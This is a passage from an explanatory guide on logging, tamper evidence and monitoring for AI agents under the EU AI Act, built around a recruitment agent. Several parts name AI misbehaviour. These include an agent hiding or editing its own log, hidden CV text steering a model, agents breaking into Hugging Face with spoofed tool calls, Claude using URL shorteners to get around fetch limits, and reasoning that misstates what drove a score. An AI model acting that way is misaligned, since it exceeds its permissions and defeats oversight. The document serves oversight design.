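  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
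  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "send_rejection",
    "parameters_hash": "9c1e...",
    "authorization_record_id": "r-0411",
    "case_id": "job-118/applicant-2217",
    "inputs_used": ["r-0367", "r-0371"],
    "approval_id": "a-58",
    "message_id": "m-90311"
  },
  "outcome": "success"
}
```

Most of the field names come from Sharif's draft, but the last four inside `action_detail` are additions. Record r-0411 is the authorisation, r-0367 is the licence lookup and r-0371 is the applicant's score. The parameters appear only as a hash, or fingerprint, so the provider has to keep the e-mail itself elsewhere. "Success" means the mail server accepted the message. If the message bounces later, a new entry should refer back to m-90311.

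### Linking the entries into a trace

A trace consists of the linked log entries of one agent session, from the instruction to the last action. The session number groups the entries, and the pointer to the previous entry puts them in order.

The order of an agent's steps is not enough to explain its decision. In Sharif's draft, each entry's parent is the entry before it. If the agent looks up a licence, opens somebody else's CV and then writes a score, the score's entry points to the wrong person's CV. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, therefore wants every entry to point to the step whose output was used, as the `inputs_used` field does in the example.

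If the recruitment agent hands ten licence checks to ten sub-agents working in parallel, Sharif gives each sub-agent its own session, and the main agent's entry for each delegation must contain that sub-agent's session number. Without that number, the provider has no reliable way to join the eleven traces.

Sessions also rarely correspond one-to-one with decisions. An agent may rank 1,000 applicants in one session, and an applicant may pass through five sessions between application and rejection. The log therefore needs an identifier for each case that stays the same across sessions.

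*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product, replacing a process that handled about 100 cases a day. The tool-call logs were good enough for debugging but did not include the case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant could not find the document retrievals and policy checks behind the decision. The team then required every tool call to carry the case number, which let internal auditors reconstruct the whole chain of calls for any case. They had to change the interface of every tool to do this, which is a good reason to include the case number from the start.

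### Where to capture the record

Software can capture an agent's actions in four places. In the table, "framework" means the ready-made program that runs the model in a loop and executes its tool calls, and "gateway" means a separate program between the agent and its tools.

| Capture point | What it captures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | The meaning of a step, such as which applicant and job it concerns | Whatever the developers forgot to log; anything a compromised agent hides |
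| The framework | Prompts, replies, tool calls and their results | Actions that a script takes outside the framework; later effects |
| A gateway | Every call through it, including refused ones | Calls that bypass it; what the model read, unless model calls pass through it too |
| The target system, such as the mail server | Actual changes, whichever route they took | The reason for the change; calls the gateway refused; the case, unless the call carries its number |

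Kainan and Hershman describe recording an agent's actions through its framework, either by subscribing to the events the framework emits or by reading the transcript it already keeps. A proxy that model and tool calls pass through can record them even if the framework emits no events.

For the recruitment agent, the gateway is probably the best main source of records, with the framework adding context and the employer's systems confirming the effects. The gateway alone cannot identify which applicant a call concerns or which inputs led to it, so the framework has to attach that information to each call. Those fields are therefore only as reliable as the framework.

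A gateway's log also misses any tool call that bypasses the gateway. Guda and colleagues prove that their automatic check of a case's log passes exactly when the case meets their five control conditions, such as using only permitted tools. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the gateway, so it no longer holds if a forgotten script makes even one direct call. Comparing records from two capture points can reveal such calls. For example, if the gateway recorded 297 rejection emails on Tuesday and the employer's mail server sent 300, three bypassed the gateway.

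A record that only the agent writes is weak evidence because one fault can corrupt both the action and the account of it. Hidden text in a CV that makes the model favour an applicant could also make it write a summary that shows nothing wrong. Ordinary program code that logs each tool call is much better than a summary by the model, but an agent that can run code with the same permissions as that code may be able to edit the log. Sharif allows agents to record themselves at the two lowest of the draft's five trust levels and recommends an independent recorder above that.

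Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

A gateway run by the provider is independent of the agent but not of the provider. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, describes the outsider's question as "can I believe this one without believing you". Hash chains and signatures make later changes detectable, but Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature does not show that the log is complete or that its contents are true.

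### Existing formats

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives monitoring tools a common vocabulary. It records each operation as a span, with a start and an end, and groups spans with the same trace number into a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's identity and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that replied. Messages, the system prompt and tool definitions are recorded only if the provider opts in, mostly because they may contain sensitive data. A provider that keeps the defaults therefore gets a good timeline of the agent's operations but little of what the agent read or wrote.

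The agent conventions also have no field for an authorisation result or a human approval, but providers can add their own. For example, *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform built on OpenTelemetry that attaches the reviewer's identity, decision and comments to the trace.

The vocabulary is still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), all five releases from v1.37 to v1.41 changed the generative-AI part, and one renamed the field for the model's vendor. The generative-AI conventions have since moved to their own repository, and TrueFoundry, another vendor, still lists them as in development. A provider should store the version of the conventions with each log, or a search for the new field name will miss older entries.

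Sharif's Agent Audit Trail fits an auditor's needs better, but it has less standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Sharif, of CyberSecAI, submitted the first version in March 2026 as an individual proposal, not as an IETF group's work. The August version adds a requirement to write some records before the action takes place.

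Each record in the August version has twelve mandatory fields and one of seven action types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event, such as the start of a session. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs at most 7.2 GB of storage a year. The records are this small because they contain only hashes of the prompts, parameters and replies. A hash can confirm that a CV produced later is the one the agent read, but nobody can recover the CV from it. If the provider does not store the content separately, the log will show that the agent read something but not what it read.

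The draft also uses "success" in two senses. It means "allowed to proceed" in a record written before an action and "completed" in one written after it, so anyone who counts successes will count many actions twice. More seriously, the draft's table of Article 12 requirements wrongly applies the minimum contents for biometric identification to every high-risk system, and it includes a duty, dropped from the final Act, to follow recognised standards. A provider may well find the fields useful, but following the draft does not establish compliance.

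The AI Security Verification Standard, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is a checklist of security requirements rather than a log format. A tester can verify each requirement, and some of them concern logging and the actions of agents. A provider could therefore use the checklist to test a log in either of the formats described above.

### The model's written reasoning

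Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Kainan and Hershman include this text in the session log, whereas Sharif makes even a hash of it optional. Article 12 does not mention such reasoning.

There is a good case for keeping the model's reasoning in the log. It may reveal a mistake that the tool calls do not, such as "the register did not answer, so she has no licence", or quote an instruction that someone hid in a CV. But it also repeats applicants' personal data, and readers easily take it for an explanation of what the model did.

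The model's written reasoning is itself an output and may not describe how the model reached its score. For example, the model could write that a job applicant lacks ward experience when her career gap lowered her score. The provider should label the reasoning in the log as text the model produced, and preferably keep it for only a short period with restricted access. The employer should check the reasoning before copying it into an explanation to the applicant.

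One way to check is to change a step, rerun the rest and see whether the outcome changes. Mahale uses a four-step toy model to show that this is harder than it sounds. Steps 1 and 3 affect nothing. Step 2 retrieves a value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and step 4 copies that value 90% of the time and inverts it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two values. In the original run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

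Redrawing step 2 at random and running step 4 again lowers the expected outcome to 0.5, an effect of −0.5. Redrawing step 1, which did nothing, and rerunning everything after it also has an effect of −0.5, because the rerun redraws step 2 as well, so the test gives the same result for step 1 as for the decisive step.

Reusing the original random numbers in the rerun solves most of the problem. Step 1 then has no effect, and step 2 still has an effect of −0.5. But in the one run in ten where step 4 inverted the value, one of the two values is always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever step 2 retrieves, and step 2 appears to have no effect even though it is the decisive step.

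Mahale turns this into a specification with twelve requirements. The log must contain the source of every random choice, so that someone can repeat it, and the state of any outside data the agent read. It must also mark the tools that are unsafe to run again, because rerunning them could, for example, send the rejection a second time. Mahale has not tried the specification on a real system. A planned experiment to test whether ordinary monitoring data identifies the steps that caused a decision did not take place because no suitable live system was available.

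Most providers of agents could not meet the requirement on randomness because the model runs on another company's servers. OpenTelemetry has a field for a random seed, but reusing the seed only makes the same result more likely. It takes less work to run the bias test with near-identical CVs, one with the career gap and one without. This measures how the model usually treats the gap, though it cannot show what happened to applicant 2217.

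### Whether system logs miss delegation and oversight

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to satisfy Article 12. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and ineffective oversight, which such a log does not capture. The paper calls this omission the interaction-trace gap.

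The paper proposes a minimum set of further records, covering transfers of authority, the system's declared role compared with its observed one, points where a person exercised oversight, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, and who owned the final decision. The set also includes "grounding signals", presumably signs that the person and the system understood each other.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly criticises the traces developers keep for debugging. A tool history may show that the agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. But the paper warns against retaining everything, because detailed logs can expose workers and users to surveillance.

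Comparing an agent's declared role with its observed role is a good idea. Officially, the recruitment agent only advises, but if a recruiter approves its rejections in bulk without reading them, the agent has in effect made the decisions. An ordinary log of opening and approval times already contains this information, but someone still has to calculate the interval between them. Misunderstandings are much harder to log, since software would first have to recognise them.

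The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but neither example shows that the extra records help investigators reach better conclusions. In *Moffatt*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A better log would hardly have changed the result, because the passenger had a screenshot of the chat and the main dispute was over who was responsible for what the chatbot said.

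The legal claim is also too broad. Article 12 requires only traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Mahale examined the three purposes the logs must serve and found that none requires an account of how the parts of a system, let alone its users, contributed to a single decision.

Some providers still have to log oversight. One of the recruitment agent's hazards is rejections without review, so its log needs the approval times. A provider of a tool with no human approver would not need them.

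Employers may also need these records to comply with Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. An employer can hardly give an honest explanation without knowing whether its recruiters read the applications. Mahale argues that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the logging duty begins. That date is uncertain, because the right concerns high-risk systems and the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

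### A log that complies but cannot support a finding

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log needs "typing" and "relations" to settle a yes-or-no question of fact. Typing assigns an event to a legal category, such as access to health data. A relation connects events, for example by showing that the agent used a piece of data in a later step or that a permission was still valid when the agent relied on it.

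Suppose the recruitment agent reads an employee's sick-leave record at 10:00 and gives her a low score at 10:05. If the log contains only the actions, their times and whether the software permitted them, a reviewer can only suspect that health data entered the scoring. To support a finding that it did, the log must also show that the record contained health data and that the model received the record's contents as input for the score.

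Janssen applies the same reasoning to four questions: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a human could intervene, whether an information barrier held, and whether delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. To establish that a human could intervene, the log must record the executed action and also show that someone had the authority and enough time to stop it.

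The argument is sound but nearly true by definition, because Janssen's "bare" log leaves out the information the questions require. He acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if real logs already contained that information. To test this, he plans to give the same cases to three expert panels. The first would receive the bare log, the second would also receive the links between events, and the third would receive the log, the links and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. He has not reported results.

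For a provider, logging which records the model received is more urgent than labelling the data by type. Two years later, a lawyer can still recognise health data from a column name, but nobody can work out which records the model received before it wrote a score unless the log links them. That link shows that the sick-leave record was available to the model, but not that it lowered the score. Janssen's criterion excludes the model's internal workings and questions of fairness and discrimination, so it does not help with the biased ranking.

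The objection based on the intended purpose is weak here, because Janssen does not claim that Article 12 requires such a log. He relies mainly on Article 14, on human oversight, and argues that a log can meet the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that oversight was possible. A provider could accept that and log the bare minimum, but this would be risky because the same log might be its best defence if an applicant alleged that the provider had misused her sick-leave record.

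### Decisions spread over several agents

When several agents share a task, a single log may not contain the whole decision. Solozobov identifies three reasons: the decision is spread over many small choices, the evidence is in separate logs, and it becomes unclear who was responsible for what.

Solozobov compares four kinds of system by how fully a log can document six aspects of a decision: its context, its logic, its connections to other systems, its quality, any human override and its timing. A log can fully document five of these for a system that follows fixed rules, but none for a system of AI agents. He proposes extensions to his record format to close the gap. He based the scores on an analysis of the systems' designs, not on real logs.

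Guda and colleagues' deployment suggests that zero is too pessimistic for some systems. An orchestrating agent coordinated four sub-agents, and auditors could still use the case number to reconstruct the chain of tool calls. But the sub-agents ran in a fixed order and reported to one orchestrator, which makes logging much easier. Agents that choose their own partners and divide up the work as they go would be harder to log.

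Company boundaries are the bigger obstacle. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep only the logs under their control. If another company's agent performs the licence check, then, as Mahale points out, nobody has to hold the complete trace. Surapani and colleagues note a similar problem under data protection law, where workflows can involve several organisations with no shared way of combining their evidence. Mahale proposes making one company accountable for the whole trace, or having all of them use a common case number and document who holds which part. A provider cannot impose either solution alone, but it can ask for one in its contracts.

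The recruitment company's own log may provide traceability appropriate to its purpose without the other agent's full log. It can show that "not confirmed" arrived at 10:31 and that the company's agent then rejected the nurse. If her licence was valid, this is enough to find the wrong answer and reopen her application. To find out why the answer was wrong, someone will need to get the other company's log before that company deletes it.

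## Protecting, keeping and giving access to the logs

The other company's log can help the nurse only if it still exists and nobody has altered it, and the same is true of the recruitment company's own log. If a rejected applicant sues, a manager might lower her score in the log to make the rejection look justified, and an ordinary database would show no trace of the edit. Software can hardly stop an administrator with full access from doing this, but it can make the change visible. Engineers call such a log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof.

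### How a hash chain reveals a change

In the Agent Audit Trail, Sharif uses the hash function SHA-256, which turns any input, from a single score to a whole CV, into a 64-character code. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share a code. Even an extra space changes the result, so Sharif requires software to put each record into a standard form before hashing it.

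In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Nobody would want to compute SHA-256 by hand, but a toy function shows the principle: multiply the number in the entry by 7, add 3 times the previous hash, and keep the last two digits. Here are three entries about applicant 2217:

| Entry | Number recorded | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licence check | 1 (confirmed) | 0 | 7 |
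| 2. Score | 61 | 7 | 48 |
| 3. Rejection | 4 (template number) | 48 | 72 |

The second hash, for example, is 7 × 61 + 3 × 7 = 448, shortened to 48.

Now the manager changes the score from 61 to 38. The hash of entry 2 becomes 7 × 38 + 3 × 7 = 287, shortened to 87. Entry 3 still contains 48, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

To hide the edit, the manager must also put 87 into entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash from 72 to 89. In a longer chain, the manager would also have to redo every later entry, but a computer can do that quickly. The edit can therefore be detected only if someone outside the manager's control has kept the original hash, 72.

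(The toy function is also easy to fool, since a score of 161 would give the same 48. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible codes, which rules out this kind of search.)

### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

Digital signatures make the chain harder to rebuild. The recording software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A manager without the private key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries, but a provider that holds the key can rebuild the chain and sign it again. Sharif's first version signs the records with the agent's own key. The key would be safer in the gateway, for the same reason that the gateway is a better recorder than the agent.

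An outside timestamp can reveal tampering by the provider itself. The recorder sends the latest hash, here 72, to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date and time without seeing the entries. If the provider later produces a chain that ends in 89, the mismatch with the timestamped 72 reveals the change. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, a qualified timestamp carries a legal presumption that its time is right and that the data have not changed since. But if the provider obtains only one timestamp a day, at midnight, it has more than 13 hours to rewrite a rejection logged at 10:42 without being detected.

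Checking one entry in a long chain can mean recomputing the hashes of thousands of others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, three other hashes are enough to prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. A court could check the entry about applicant 2217 this way without reading anything about the other applicants.

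The proof grows slowly, by one hash each time the log doubles. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a Merkle-tree log for agents on personal computers and measured a proof of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. The system processed the median action in less than 1.3 milliseconds and handled about 400 actions per second. These timings include permission checks and other controls, so the tree alone takes less time. At that rate the recruitment agent could log 10,000 actions in 25 seconds, far less time than a language model needs to choose them.

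Tamper evidence is also cheap to store. In Sharif's format, a hash and a signature together add about 150 characters to each entry, or roughly half a gigabyte a year for an agent that writes 10,000 entries a day. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave tamper evidence out.

### What a valid chain cannot show

Zhang's system resists an agent that tries to alter its own history, but a person with full administrator rights can stop the program, edit the storage and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves the defence against that person, which includes depositing the tree's root somewhere outside, to future work. The administrator usually works for the company that keeps the log, so a provider that wants outsiders to trust its log should start with the outside deposit.

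Someone could also delete an entire session without being detected, because Sharif gives each session its own chain and the deletion breaks no link in the others. The provider could make such deletions detectable by including the number of sessions so far in each timestamped record.

A log with a valid chain can still be incomplete or false. If the gateway was down when the agent sent the rejection, the chain contains only the licence check and the score, yet it passes every test.

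A timestamp makes even a false entry more useful. It shows that the entry existed before the applicant complained, so the provider cannot have invented it in response.

### Whether the law requires tamper-proof logs

Article 12 does not require proof that nobody has altered the logs, although vendors often claim that it does. Mickai's *The clause most AI logging will fail* describes a "quiet requirement" in the Act to prove this, but its own introduction calls the question "unwritten".

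The better legal argument rests on cybersecurity. Article 15(5), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It does not mention logs, but an intruder who can erase the log can also hide an attack on the scores, so protecting the system arguably includes protecting its log. That is a fair argument for access controls. However, a provider that edits its own log is not an unauthorised third party, so Article 15 gives no basis for requiring logs that the provider itself cannot alter.

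The standards may go further. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft European logging standard, has a clause headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy" among its requirements for implementing logging, but only the clause's heading is public. The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which suggests that at least one requirement uses the term.

The international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), requires an organisation to identify what is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of its logs. Checks for tampering are optional, because the draft lists them among the things that logging "can include". According to VDE, the draft also calls for secure backups and for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. None of these provisions requires hash chains, and following the standards will be voluntary.

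The Act leaves the provider to decide how a falsified log would be detected, but falsifying one still carries legal risk. If the provider gives an authority misleading information in reply to a request, Article 99(5) allows a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. Replacing an entry within the retention period also arguably breaches the duty to keep it.

### How long to keep the logs

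Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26(6) sets the same rule for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, may provide otherwise.

People often remember the six-month minimum for keeping logs but forget that a system's purpose can require a longer period. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds compliance gaps in questionnaires completed by companies. Its retention rule compares the stated period with six months, and it made no mistakes in a test on nine AI systems. But a provider that deleted its recruitment system's logs after seven months would pass, even if the system's purpose required keeping them for two years.

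The Act does not specify when the retention period starts. If the provider counts from each entry, it could delete a January licence check in July, before the agent rejects the applicant in August. Counting from the end of each case avoids this.

Discrimination claims are the clearest reason to keep a recruitment log for longer than six months. Punzi and colleagues note that the Act applies to hiring alongside labour and anti-discrimination law, and the time limits in those laws vary widely. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to make a claim and three more to sue, so six months is just enough. French law allows five years from the day the discrimination comes to light.

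Bias may also take more than six months to become measurable. Suppose the agent shortlists 5% of applicants with a career gap and 10% of those without, and the employer receives 50 applications a month, 20 of them from people with a gap. After six months, the agent has shortlisted 6 of 120 and 18 of 180. If it treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a difference this large about 12% of the time. An employer that keeps its logs for a year, instead of deleting them after six months, would have counts of 12 of 240 and 36 of 360, and that probability would fall to about 3%.

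A provider that follows prEN 18229-1 and treats a lost job as irreversible harm could not stop at six months either.

Both articles cover only the logs under the company's control. If the recruitment company hosts the agent, it controls the gateway's log, and the employer may see only a dashboard. The contract should then entitle the employer to a copy of the log, particularly when the contract ends. The employer controls the mail server's log, but that log may fall outside Article 26(6) because the mail server produces it, not the AI system. The employer should still keep it for the same period, to be able to confirm what the agent actually sent.

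Some employers will not know that they have a log to keep. *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), from another vendor, FireTail, gives the example of a screening browser extension that three team members use without the company's knowledge. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists proof of log retention among the gaps. An employer could obtain such proof by retrieving a five-month-old entry every quarter and recording the result.

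Article 19 also leaves unclear which records the six months apply to. "The logs referred to in Article 12(1)" could mean everything an agent records automatically or only the records that serve the purposes in Article 12. The narrower reading makes more sense, since otherwise a provider would have to keep even debugging details for six months. A provider that relies on it should document which records belong to the Article 12 log and why the others do not.

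Banks and other financial institutions with internal governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. This rule applies to the company whatever the system does, so it seems to cover a bank's recruitment agent as well as its credit scoring. Under Article 74(6), however, the financial supervisor is normally the responsible authority only where the system's use is directly connected with financial services (European Commission, *Article 74*). A bank may therefore have to keep its hiring logs with its financial services documentation but show them to an authority other than the financial supervisor.

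Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios points out. Most logs are kept for much less time. An investigator in the eighth year could therefore find a description of how the agent was supposed to rank nurses but no record of how it actually ranked them.

### Access for authorities and applicants

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs under its control if the authority sends a reasoned request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*. The authority must treat the logs as confidential. The article sets no deadline or format. The Act has no equivalent paragraph on deployers' logs, but Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate with authorities.

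Source code is much harder for an authority to get. Article 74(13) allows access only if the code is necessary to assess conformity and if tests based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient. The log will often be an authority's first direct evidence of how the agent behaved.

A provider should practise answering a request before one arrives. If an authority asks for all rejections for nursing job 118 in March, for example, case numbers let the provider export only those entries, along with the Merkle proofs and timestamps the authority needs to check them. VDE reports that the international draft lets third parties have logs only if they can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. That condition is sensible for an outside auditor, but a provider could hardly impose it on an authority, since Article 21 doesn't make access depend on it.

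Applicants can ask for their own personal data, including data in logs, under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but they can't use Article 21 of the AI Act. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people may learn from access logs when and why someone consulted their data. They are not generally entitled to the names of the employees who consulted it, unless they need the names to exercise their rights.

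### Applicants' data in the log

A log of CVs, scores and sick-leave queries is a risk to the people it is meant to protect. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so companies must still collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary.

The duty to log gives the company a legal basis for recording the entries the Act requires, but not for everything an engineer might find useful. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for deletion schedules. To keep logs longer, the company needs a reason it can explain, such as the time limit for discrimination claims. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in mid-2026 that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, possibly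 for adoption by the end of the year.

Separating the content from the record of events resolves much of the conflict. The recruitment company and the employer could divide the data like this:

| Data | Storage | Period | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event entries: codes, times, tools, results, scores | Hash-chained log | Until applicants can no longer sue | Compliance staff |
| Content: CVs, prompts, e-mails | Separate encrypted store | Six months, or longer for an open case | Investigators, whose access the store also logs |
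| List that links applicant codes to names | Employer's own system | As long as the event entries | Two named members of the HR department |
| Monthly totals by group | Bias reports | As long as the system is in use | Everyone who monitors bias |

The event entries remain personal data as long as the list of names exists. The monthly totals usually are not personal data, but a total can still identify someone if a group had only one applicant that month, so the employer should merge such months with others.

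Redaction reduces the risk further. Software can remove telephone numbers and addresses before it writes the content to the log, though it will be less reliable at detecting personal information in a sentence such as "I spent 2024 recovering from surgery". It must redact before it computes the hash, because a later redaction would cause the same hash mismatch as tampering.

### Erasure requests and append-only logs

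Suppose that two months after her rejection, applicant 2217 asks the company to erase her data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her that right, but exempts data that the company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The company can therefore refuse to erase the log entries that Article 12 of the AI Act requires. It should still delete her other data, such as a spare copy of her CV in a debugging file.

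Once the retention period ends, the company also has to delete the entries, which the hash chain makes difficult. Removing entry 2 from the example would leave entry 3 pointing to nothing. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted entry with a tombstone, a record that preserves the chain. In the example, the tombstone would have to keep the 48. A reader could then confirm that entry 3 still follows from 48, but not that the 48 came from a score of 61. A dishonest provider could use tombstones to hide embarrassing entries, so each tombstone needs its own record of who ordered the deletion and why.

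The remaining hash can also reveal the data. A score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, and anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the recorder can add a long random number to the data before hashing, and delete that number along with the content.

An alternative is to encrypt each applicant's content with a separate key and destroy the key when the content is due for deletion. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable without the tedious work of finding them.

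Many companies can avoid most of this work by starting a new chain for each month or each job. When the last case in a chain expires, they can delete the whole chain because no other chain depends on it.

### Records of how employees work

The log that shows whether recruiters review rejections also shows how fast each recruiter works, when they take breaks and how often they disagree with the agent. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The GDPR requires the employer to tell recruiters about the logging even if Article 26(7) does not cover them. An employer might argue that it does not, because it refers to workers who will be "subject to" the system and recruiters are its users.

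National law can require employers to do more than provide information. In Germany, a works council has a say over technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a log of approval times fits that description. Employers there should expect to negotiate before switching on the logging.

Sharif recommends recording a pseudonym or a role for the person who overrides an agent. A role is not enough for the recruitment agent, because if every entry contains only "recruiter", nobody can tell whether one person approved 300 rejections in 40 seconds or ten people shared the work. With pseudonyms, they can. The employer can have someone outside the recruiters' line of management keep the list of names, to be opened only when an applicant's case requires it.

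The employer should also state in writing that managers may not use the log for performance reviews. Recruiters who expect to be judged on it have a reason to leave each application open for two minutes without reading it, just to look thorough. The approval times would then no longer show whether anyone had reviewed the rejections.

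## Detecting forbidden and abnormal actions

An agent that writes 10,000 log entries a day produces far more than an employer's staff can read, so software has to pick out the few that need attention. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says monitoring should detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody approved. A detection can then trigger an automatic safeguard or human review.

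### Unauthorised and abnormal actions

An unauthorised action breaks a stated rule, while an abnormal action departs from the agent's usual behaviour. The recruitment agent can take an action that is one but not the other.

Suppose the employer misconfigures the e-mail tool on the first day, so that the agent sends every rejection without the recruiter's approval that the rules require. A month later, comparing the agent's actions with its past behaviour would reveal nothing odd, because it has always sent rejections this way. Now suppose a nearby hospital closes and 600 nurses apply over one weekend. The agent looks up 600 licences on a Sunday night, thirty times its usual number, but every lookup is within the rules.

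Persistent faults that look normal occur in practice. The identity-check agents that Guda and colleagues deployed kept asking for checks on customers who no longer needed them, because an outdated policy was still in the agents' document store. The team discovered this through an internal audit, not by simulating attacks.

To detect an unauthorised action, software needs the rule in a form it can check. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold valid credentials and still lack authority for a particular request. For example, the recruitment agent's database account can open the sick-leave table, so the database returns the data when the agent queries it. The software can detect that the query is forbidden only if someone has given it a list of approved tables.

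Four kinds of detector can look for such actions:

| Detector | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One tool call | Compares the tool, recipient or table with a list | Allow or refuse | Misses harmful sequences of permitted calls |
| Path policy | The proposed call and the session so far | Checks which steps came before | A score from 0 to 1 | Misses sequences for which nobody wrote a policy |
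| Statistical comparison | Counts, times or sequences from many sessions | Measures the distance from past behaviour | An anomaly score | Misses faults present from the start; flags harmless changes |
| Language model as reviewer | The trace, with or without the agent's written reasoning | Assesses the trace against written instructions | A rating and an explanation | Makes errors that are hard to predict |

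### Fixed rules on single calls

The gateway between the recruitment agent and its tools might refuse any query to a table outside the approved list, or any e-mail to an address that belongs to neither an applicant nor the employer. Such checks take almost no time, as Zhang's tests showed, and an auditor can repeat them later and get the same result.

A rule covers only the actions its writer anticipated. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

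A fixed rule also does not account for what happened before the call. The rules allow the recruitment agent to read a confidential reference from an applicant's former manager and to e-mail applicants. But if it reads the reference and then e-mails the applicant, the e-mail could reveal what the manager wrote.

### Policies over the whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a formal model for catching such sequences. They define a policy as a function of four inputs, π(A, P, s*, Σ), whose output is a number from 0 to 1:

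- A is the agent's identity, together with registered details such as its purpose and owner;
- P is the path so far, a list of completed steps, each with its type, input and output;
- s* is the action the agent proposes to take next, which has a type and an input but no output yet;
- Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

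The output is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

Take the policy "no e-mail may leave the company after the agent has read a restricted file, unless a recruiter has approved that e-mail". The function returns 1 if the agent proposes an outgoing e-mail, the session already contains a restricted read, and no recruiter has approved the message. Otherwise it returns 0. If the confidential reference counts as a restricted file, a session could look like this:

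| Proposed action | Restricted file already read? | This e-mail approved? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the applicant's CV | No | – | 0 |
| 2. E-mail her to confirm receipt | No | No | 0 |
| 3. Read the confidential reference | No | – | 0 |
| 4. E-mail her an explanation of her score | Yes | No | 1 |
| 5. Send the same e-mail after a recruiter approves it | Yes | Yes | 0 |

At step 4, the gateway holds the e-mail until a recruiter has checked that it reveals nothing from the reference. The software only needs to store whether the agent has read a restricted file and which messages a recruiter has approved, so it doesn't have to reread the whole session at each step.

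Kaptein and colleagues' example approval policy is looser. It returns 0 once the session contains any human approval, so a recruiter who approves one e-mail also clears every later e-mail in that session. The provider can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved message with the approval, which also reveals any change the agent later makes to the text.

Under the stricter policy, if the agent handles 1,000 applicants in one session and reads a single reference early on, every later e-mail needs approval, including routine ones about interview times. The provider could limit the policy to e-mails about the same applicant, but the reference may still be in the text the model is working from, and a sentence from it could turn up in another applicant's e-mail. Starting a new session for each applicant is safer.

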